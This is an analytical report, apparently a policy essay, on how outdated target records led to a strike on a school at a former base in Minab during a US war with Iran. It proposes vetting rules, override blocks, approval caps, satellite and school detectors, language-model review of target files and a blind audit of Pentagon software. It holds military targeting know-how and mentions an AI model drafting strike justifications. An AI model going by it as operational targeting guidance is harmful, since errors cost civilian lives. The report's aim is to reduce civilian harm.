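There appears to be no public estimate of how often military buildings become schools, clinics or homes. The Minab compound is only one example, but it lost two buildings to civilian use within a decade. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that new walls cut off the clinic from the surrounding buildings in 2022. Other analysts of the images have suggested that the clinic was walled off around 2024.

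Amnesty International counted 13 directly hit structures, including the school. If those were all the buildings on the original base, two changes in the 13 years from 2013 give a very rough rate of about 1.2% a year. The base may also have had buildings that were not hit, which would lower the rate. More importantly, this base is not typical, because people studied it because one of its changed buildings had been struck. The calculation therefore shows only that 1% is not an absurd guess.

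The first day of the war is weak evidence for a lower rate. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, and outsiders know of only two changed sites among them, the school and the clinic beside it. If the whole list had rested on seven-year-old evidence and λ were 1%, dozens of the targets would have been changed sites. But much of the list had newer evidence, reviewers may have removed some changed sites, and a small clinic or a family home in a former barracks might not have attracted attention after a strike.

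The DIA could measure λ directly by drawing 1,000 records at random from those with five-year-old evidence and finding out what each site is now. If λ is 1%, about 49 sites will have changed, and that result would place the true rate between roughly 0.7% and 1.3%. This would take one analyst about a year. Sampling each type of site separately would take more work but would replace the invented rates in the table with measured ones.

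### Vetting before a planned campaign

Vetting was optional before the war with Iran, and Central Command also had a backlog. In *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary of CNN's reporting for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 袁 (2026) writes that senior Pentagon officials kept pressing lower-ranking officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts had time to update only the "high-level" targets: missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. Many lower-level targets, including the school, still had old records when the war began, some of them ten years old.

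A rule that every target must pass vetting would have exposed the backlog before the first strike. Vetting 1,000 targets one session after another would take about two years, but the agencies could finish in about 20 weeks if the rule covered only the 200 riskiest, such as buildings in towns and sites with shared boundaries. They could do this in peacetime, since most of these buildings are in war plans long before anyone orders an attack.

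Agencies abstain on sites they have not watched, so the rule should also require at least one agency to confirm the site's current function from evidence no older than the expiry limit.

Human Rights Watch says that US forces had in recent years begun to use several intelligence sources, consult teams that advised on nearby civilians, and confirm that a target was lawful before striking it. A rule requiring these checks would therefore make a recent practice harder to abandon.

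### Comparing targets with public maps

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope software will check targets against services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. The Pentagon has since announced a similar initiative using AI agents, according to the same report. The Minab school would have been a good candidate for such a check, because the Philadelphia Inquirer found its play area on Google Earth in images from as early as 2017.

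The comparison has to use at least one source from outside the military's own database, since the no-strike list depends on the same category codes as the target list. The software should match sites by location and search a margin around each target in case a boundary has moved.

Looking up targets one at a time on a commercial website could reveal which sites a force plans to attack. A force can avoid this by downloading the map of the whole country and searching its own copy. False alarms are a bigger problem, because public maps contain closed schools, misplaced pins and duplicate entries that people must spend time ruling out. The next section covers how well software can find changed sites.

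### Looking again shortly before launch

Reviewers usually check a target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but they have software compare old and new images only if they notice an anomaly. Semafor points out that without such a comparison, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. If the comparison ran automatically for every fixed site, reviewers would no longer have to notice an anomaly before getting the comparison they need to see it.

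Images recent enough to meet the existing 90-day limit could have exposed the mistake. According to 袁, a satellite image from December 2025, taken at most 89 days before the strike, shows what appear to be many people playing in the schoolyard.

If an analyst needs ten minutes to study a pair of images and write down what the building seems to be, checking 1,000 targets takes 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. The hour and day an image is taken matter as much as how recent it is. A school is empty at night and on holidays, so an image taken then is little help in judging who will be there on a Saturday morning. Where cloud or air defences prevent a new image, the commander can wait, use another source or leave the site out of the first wave of strikes.

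### Stopping the later weapons

Newer Tomahawks have a two-way satellite link, so controllers can redirect them in flight. A missile that takes an hour to reach its target leaves some time to act on a late warning, if the person with the warning can reach the controllers. At Kunduz, commands took almost 20 minutes to connect calls from hospital staff with the gunship overhead. A force would need a single contact point with the authority to halt an attack on any site where someone reports civilians.

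The missiles at Minab probably landed too close together for anyone to reassess the target between them. A second look would require several minutes between weapons and a drone or satellite watching the target. Waiting is a poor choice against a missile launcher, because its crew would drive away. The delay is much less of a drawback when the target is a storage building, although soldiers could leave during the gap and the drone could be at risk.

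A gap between missiles would come too late for anyone the first one killed. It also works only if the people watching the target are prepared to see something other than what the target folder describes, which the analysts in the 2021 Kabul strike were not.

### Should officers be able to click past a warning?

Several of these checks would produce a warning that a record is too old, but US databases already had such warnings. 袁 reports that both MIDB and its replacement, MARS, clearly indicated that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as repeated. Commanders bypassed them, so another warning of the same kind would probably achieve little.

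People dismiss warnings like these because the flagged record is usually still correct. If λ is 1% and the evidence is seven years old, about 93 of every 100 flagged sites are still military. A commander who ignores every flag is right about those sites and may never learn that the other seven or so had changed. When nearly every record has a flag, the flags also don't help anyone decide which site to check first.

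Crootof suggests that the military learn from other high-risk industries how to design systems that people and machines operate together. Hospitals have studied this problem closely in prescribing software, which warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

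Two randomised trials led by the epidemiologist Brian Strom tested stronger alert designs for orders involving the blood thinner warfarin. One, *Randomized Clinical Trial of a Customized Electronic Alert Requiring an Affirmative Response* (2010), compared a passive alert with one that clinicians had to answer. Clinicians dropped the risky order after 28% of the passive alerts and 25% of those requiring an answer, so the extra step brought no improvement.

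The other trial, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (2010), tested an alert that nearly blocked the order. Clinicians who got the alert dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it.

These results suggest that asking officers to type a reason will not change much if they can then carry on. A block works better, but it will sometimes stop an attack that should go ahead. Prescribing a drug is very different from approving a strike, so the percentages do not apply to targeting. The direction of both results is still relevant, since officers preparing for a war are under at least as much pressure to continue as a doctor on a ward.

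| | Warning that officers can dismiss | Block with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| What happens by default | The target stays on the list | The target comes off the list |
| What an override takes | A click, possibly for many targets at once | A separate reason for each target, from a named senior officer |
| What investigators find later | Perhaps a log entry | The officer's name, the reason and the evidence the officer had seen |
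| Main danger | Officers dismiss it from habit | It delays an urgent and lawful attack |

If an officer could paste "operational necessity" into 1,000 records, the block would be no more effective than a warning the officer could dismiss. If writing each reason took ten minutes, overriding the block for all 1,000 would take 167 hours, which no single commander could spare before an opening assault. A ten-minute override would still be much quicker than a two-hour check, so someone outside the command should read the reasons afterwards.

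The rank of the officer who approves overrides matters too. ProPublica, citing more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, reports that Trump and his aides lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force. A defense secretary could also lower the rank needed to approve overrides. Congress could prevent this by setting a minimum rank in law.

Written procedures have also often failed when commanders were in a hurry. A Lawfare commentary on an earlier *New York Times* investigation of civilian deaths describes the US targeting process as disciplined but calls it disturbing that forces had "routinely circumvented" it. A block would therefore have to be built into the software that passes targets to weapons planners, not just written in a manual. Even then, staff could get around it by entering an old building as a new target or calling a planned strike urgent.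 Troops under fire need an exemption, and auditors could check whether staff had used it for planned targets.

### What are the objections?

An enemy could exploit the checks by painting a football pitch beside a barracks or adding an imaginary school to a public map. Enemies already hide their equipment, and a Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. A flag should therefore prompt a person to look at the site and should not settle the site's status by itself. Imitating hundreds of children arriving every school morning is much harder than painting a playground, which soldiers can do in an afternoon. If a deception succeeds, the attacker loses a target, at least for a time, whereas a strike based on an outdated record can kill a school full of children.

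Hegseth alleged after the Minab strike that Iran was using schools to launch attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If a school is being used this way, recent evidence of the launches could justify an attack that an old record could not, which is another reason to gather new evidence.

Satellites and analysts are scarce, especially in the first days of a war, but the shortage of analysts is probably more serious for fixed sites. CSIS describes a military that collects more images than people can study, and commercial companies had photographed Minab many times. A force that can't check every site can start with those with the oldest evidence, the highest λ and the most people who might be inside.

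An expiry date in months would be useless for a mobile target. If a launcher leaves its position every six hours on average, the chance that it has gone within an hour of the last sighting is 1 − e^(−1/6), or about 15%, so the crew needs to watch it until the attack. Public maps and recent images remain useful for identifying fixed sites around the launcher, such as schools.

The most serious objection is that delay helps the enemy. An enemy that survives the first day can fire its missiles, hide its commanders and kill people whom an earlier strike would have saved. Checks that take weeks would be indefensible for targets such as missiles and commanders.

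But analysts had already updated the urgent targets before the war with Iran. The records they had not updated were for targets they considered less important, so a delay would have mattered least for the targets with the greatest risk of a mistake.

The large number of strikes may also have achieved little. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Iran was still striking at US forces in the region in late November, nearly nine months after a first day with more than 1,000 targets. This weakens the claim that the United States needed to include a few hundred doubtful buildings, though it doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have done better, and some of the early strikes may have prevented attacks. Mistaken strikes also consume resources, as Crootof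 points out, since a missile that hits a school can no longer be used against the enemy.

### Matching approvals to the capacity to check

All of these checks fail if a command approves targets faster than its staff can carry them out. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war largely worked as programmed, while the people using them may simply have been unable to keep up. A cap would tie the two together:

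targets approved per day ≤ analysts × hours per shift / hours per check.

If each check took two hours, fifty analysts working eight-hour shifts could support 200 approvals a day. Faster software would raise that number only if it shortened the checks without making them less reliable.

The Joint Staff already applies this idea on a small scale by limiting the size of vetting sessions. A cap would extend it to approving strikes.

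The cap could still allow a large opening assault, because a check stays valid until it expires. Ten full-time analysts could recheck about 5,200 sites every six months, and a commander could strike 1,000 of them on the first day after a final comparison of images. Once the checked sites ran out, new approvals would fall to the daily rate. A government that wanted a longer list would have to hire more analysts before the war.

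Commanders under pressure would have an incentive to redefine a check as something quicker. If they cut it from two hours to 20 minutes, the same 50 analysts could support 1,200 approvals a day. The rule would therefore have to state what a check includes, such as a dated image, a search of public sources and a written conclusion about the building's present use. Planted test records, suggested earlier for exercises, could show whether analysts followed the rule.

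Under such a rule, a commander with 1,000 proposed targets and current checks for 600 could attack those 600, but would have to hold the other 400 until an analyst had examined them or a senior officer had signed a reason for each one.

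## Can AI find outdated target records?

Analysts' time limits how many records a command can recheck, so software that picked out the doubtful ones would let the same staff cover more records. The software could compare satellite images taken years apart, recognise schools and clinics in overhead images, look up coordinates in public sources, or use a language model to check the whole target file for contradictions. Of these methods, only school recognition has published error rates that bear closely on the task, and those come from civilian mapping projects.

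### Comparing images over time

A change detector compares two aligned images of the same place. In a common design, called a Siamese network, the same learned filters process both images, and the software marks where the results differ.

Most of the training data shows buildings being built or demolished, often in only a few places. *FOTBCD* (2026) describes two older collections, one covering 20 regions of Texas and the other a single pair of images of Christchurch, New Zealand. Models trained on such data learn local building styles and perform poorly elsewhere. The paper introduces a French collection that covers 28 departments, with three kept back for testing. This collection labels each pixel as changed or unchanged, so even a high score on it would not show what share of converted buildings a detector finds.

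Change detectors often raise false alarms. *Remote Sensing Change Detection via Weak Temporal Supervision* (2026) compares several detectors over about 55 square kilometres around Lille, in northern France. Some flagged shifting shadows as changes, and one detected real demolitions and building work but also raised an overwhelming number of false alarms. The researchers' own detector raised fewer false alarms on satellite images but was more likely to miss changes.

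The conversion at Minab would have been harder to detect because the building stayed in place. A system that detects only new or demolished buildings could miss it even when working perfectly.

The software also needs an earlier image that predates the change. The old pictures of Minab probably showed the pitch already, so comparing them with a fresh image might have shown no difference at the school. The software would have needed an image from about 2013 or earlier, when the building was still part of the base.

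A real change to a site also doesn't establish that the site has a new use. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026), a paper about Indian cities, similarly notes that an inspector still has to compare a change with plans and permits to identify a building violation. If a new wall appears at a site in a target database, that is a reason to find out who uses the site now.

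### Recognising schools from above

UNICEF, the UN children's agency, maps schools so that governments can connect them to the internet. *Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity* (Tingzon, Ozturk and Dotu, 2024) describes detectors trained for ten African countries. Each detector predicts whether an image of an area 300 metres across contains a school. A second step finds the part of the image that most influenced the prediction and converts its location to coordinates. Playgrounds, sports fields and clusters of buildings are typical signs of a school.

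Elmimouni, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *Signal from Space*, tested how well a detector trained on American schools worked in Lesotho, in southern Africa.

| Test | Share of schools found | Share of flags that were schools |
|---|---|---|
| Ten African countries, one detector each | 92–99.7% | 87–97% |
| Lesotho, US-trained detector | 47% | 30% |
| Lesotho, detector trained only on local images | 88% | 88% |
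| Lesotho, US-trained detector tuned on local images | 95% | 84% |
| Senegal, whole country, compared with the government's list | 77% | 57% |

Local tuning made the difference in Lesotho, and it took only 200 training images. A military could probably label that many schools in Iran in a few days. If it skipped this step, it might miss half of the schools there.

The Senegal figures are less reliable because the government's list also has errors. The detector marked 12,352 sites, and 5,369 of them matched no school on the list. Some of those are false alarms, and others are probably schools that nobody had mapped. Some of the 2,050 listed schools that the detector failed to match have wrong coordinates.

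The test-set results look better than a military user should expect. Tingzon and colleagues removed images in which they could not tell the school from the buildings around it, so the scores leave out the hardest cases. Schools also made up a third of the test images but would be far rarer on a target list. In the Senegal test set, the detector found 99.7% of schools, and 94% of its flags were right. These figures imply it wrongly flagged about 3% of the other images. On a list of 1,000 records that included ten schools, it would flag about 41 records, and only ten (24%) would be schools.

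Clinics need a separate detector. Both teams used hospitals as examples of buildings that are not schools, which trains the software not to flag them. Their software might have flagged the school at Minab but missed the clinic next door.

### Looking up the site in public sources

Software can also compare a target's coordinates with maps, school registers and websites. This would have been easy at Minab, where the school had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times.

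Coverage is much worse in some countries. Tingzon and colleagues report that Kenya has about 33,000 schools but coordinates for only about 7,000 of them. Officials in Senegal estimate that about 20% of their schools' locations are missing. The gaps are often in rural and remote areas. Some governments that lack a school's exact location record it as the centre of its administrative district.

Reference maps go out of date as well. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) tests software against Poland's official building database, which officials update every three to five years. The researchers left out places where buildings had changed between 2019 and 2025. That is fair for testing building detection, but it removes the kind of site that a check for outdated records has to find.

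When coordinates are imprecise, someone has to choose how far around each target to search. Tingzon and colleagues count a detection as a match if it lies within 250 metres of a listed school. With that margin, a search would flag every building in a small base beside a school. Planners need to know about a school that close anyway, but someone would still have to work out whether any building on the target list is the school itself.

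Defense One (2026) suggests that public sources such as social media probably become more useful once a war has started. That is too late to help with targets for the first morning of the war.

### Having a language model read the file

Suppose the folder on the walled compound contains a 2012 function code for a naval store, a 2019 caption that mentions "painted markings and a new street gate", and a 2025 approval. A language model could point out that the caption doesn't fit a naval store and that the newest evidence for the code dates from 2012. It should quote both passages so that an analyst can check them in a minute.

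There appear to be no published error rates for AI that looks for outdated target records. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who thinks language models need extreme care wherever accuracy matters. Sikka argues that a model does a limited amount of computation for each word or word fragment it handles, so it will make things up when a task needs more. His argument shows that some tasks are beyond these models, but not that reading a target folder is one of them. Developers can also split the review of a folder into small questions, such as the date of the latest evidence for each claim.

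Whether a model finds an outdated record depends as much on what it is asked to do as on its ability. Air Force Times reports that Claude, used within Maven, drafted legal justifications for strikes. A model asked to justify an attack will look for evidence that the building is military, but checking the target requires looking for evidence that it is not. It would be safer to give the check to a separate model that has not seen the justification.

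A model cannot find a contradiction if the file contains only one side of it. The analyst's 2019 note about Minab was stored in an unconnected tool, so even a model that read the target folder perfectly would have missed it. The model might still have noticed the pitch if the folder included the pictures.

### What the Pentagon has added

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military also added more open-source information and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Palantir says, in a description Erfan quotes from Bloomberg, that the new functions look for anything that would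 disqualify a target and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed".

These are the right aims, but no published data show how many outdated records the function finds, how many accurate ones it wrongly flags, or whether it runs on every target. Some defense officials still worry that old intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes.

The Pentagon's later work on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) is mainly about speed. On 25 June 2026 it announced Agent Network, which will scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* lists the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners, but not Central Command. In it, the department promises rigorous testing but does not mention rechecking stored records. The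 agents could probably also compare targets with public maps, but the announcement does not show that they will.

An intelligence security official told Defense One that it will be nearly impossible to govern all the agents now coming into use across the department. An agent that checks target records would be easier to control than most, because it needs permission only to read the records and flag possible problems.

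### A worked example: 1,000 records

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A list has 1,000 records, and ten of the sites have passed into civilian use. A detector finds 90% of the converted sites and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- converted sites flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- military sites wrongly flagged: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5
- total flags: about 59

Nine of the detector's 59 flags are correct, and it misses one converted site. At two hours per check, analysts would need about 118 hours to check the flagged records, compared with 2,000 hours for the whole list.

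| Detector | Flags | Converted sites flagged | Converted sites missed | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 59 | 9 | 1 | 118 |
| Finds 99%, wrongly flags 20% | 208 | About 10 | About 0.1 | 416 |
| Finds 47%, wrongly flags 5% | 54 | About 5 | About 5 | 108 |

The second row shows the same kind of detector on a more sensitive setting. This setting takes another 298 hours and would usually find the tenth site, which seems worthwhile if the site might be a school. Tingzon and colleagues made a similar choice, because people can remove false alarms later but can't easily add schools the software missed.

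The third row uses the untuned detector's 47% detection rate from Lesotho. A detector with that rate misses about five converted sites instead of one, but it produces almost as many flags as the first detector, so staff could not tell from their workload that it was failing.

Analysts also make mistakes when they review flagged records. If they recognise 90% of the converted sites that the first detector flags, the detector and analysts together find about eight of the ten. Analysts who checked every record with the same skill would find nine.

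At the Iran campaign's pace of 13,000 targets in 38 days, the first detector would raise about 20 flags a day, enough work for five analysts. The Pentagon has been cutting the staff who might do that work. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, relays a report that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 people to nine during 2025.

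### Why an unflagged record is still unverified

In the example, the detector leaves about 941 records unflagged, and one of them is a converted site. The chance that an unflagged record is a converted site is therefore about 1 in 940, down from 1 in 100 before screening. But on a list of 13,000 records with the same share of conversions, the detector would miss 13 converted sites, and any of them could be a school full of people.

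The lack of a flag also doesn't show that the site is a naval store. Cloud may have covered the image, the public map may be blank there, or the detector may not have been trained on schools of that kind. The software should therefore report separately the sites it could not check, and analysts should examine those sites themselves. An inexpensive screen may become part of feasible verification, but it does not replace the evidence of military use that the law still requires.

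The software's confidence rating is a poor guide to which results need checking. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence, a general told Defense One, according to Air Force Times. He said this happened because the system was trained on the wrong data.

### What would a checker miss?

Some changes in how a building is used cannot be seen from above. The Chinese embassy in Belgrade looked like an office block, and families slept in the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad without any change to the building. A clinic on the second floor of a former barracks would look the same as the barracks. A better image detector would not reveal the clinic, but registers, local websites or a human source might.

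Deception mostly produces false alarms, because an enemy has much more reason to make a barracks look like a school than the reverse. If soldiers painted sports pitches beside 50 of the 990 military sites in the example and the detector flagged all 50, the total would rise from 59 flags to about 106. Analysts would need about 94 more hours to review the extra flags, and the converted sites would be harder to spot among the fakes.

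Shared data is a more serious weakness because it goes unnoticed. If two independent checks each miss 10% of converted sites, together they will miss only 1%. But if the second check uses the same records as the first, as a comparison of the target list with the no-strike list would, together they can still miss 10%.

A correct finding also has to reach the target record. The 2019 note on Minab never reached it, so a better detector connected to the same system might have made no difference. With expiry dates and automatic blocks, a flag would have some effect even if nobody edited the record.

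### A blind audit

A test of Maven's function should start with sites known to have changed use. A random sample of 1,000 records might contain only ten such sites, too few to distinguish a good checker from a mediocre one. Former bases are a better source, because many countries have turned barracks and depots into schools, clinics or housing, and local records show when.

The audit could run as follows:

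1. An outside body, such as the GAO, collects 400 converted sites and 400 that are still military. They come from several regions and include conversions with no visible signs.
2. For each site it builds a target file as it would have looked before any conversion, with the old function code and the old images.
3. It mixes the files and keeps the answers from the developers, the analysts and the command.
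4. One team of analysts works without the software and another works with it. Both have the same number of hours and may use any newer images and public sources.
5. The auditors count the converted sites that each team finds, the military sites it wrongly rejects and the sites it reports as impossible to check.

If a detector found 90% of 400 converted sites, its true detection rate would be between roughly 87% and 93%. With 100 sites, the range would be about 83% to 94%. The auditors should also publish results for each region and type of building, since an average could hide that a detector finds nearly every rural school but few city clinics. The test should exclude Minab because the developers changed Maven in response to it.

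An equal mix of converted and military sites would make analysts more suspicious than they would be in practice, so the auditors should repeat the test with a long list in which few sites have been converted. That version would show whether analysts stop looking at records that the software doesn't flag.

To compare products, the auditors could set a limit on the share of converted sites a checker may miss, then count the records it sends for review. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* proposes a similar measure for cities, the share of the area sent for review at a fixed rate of missed changes. If the limit were 2% and one checker met it by flagging 100 of every 1,000 records while another had to flag 600, analysts using the first would have one-sixth as many records to review. If the team with the software found no more converted sites than the team without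 it, the software would have added nothing in the time available.
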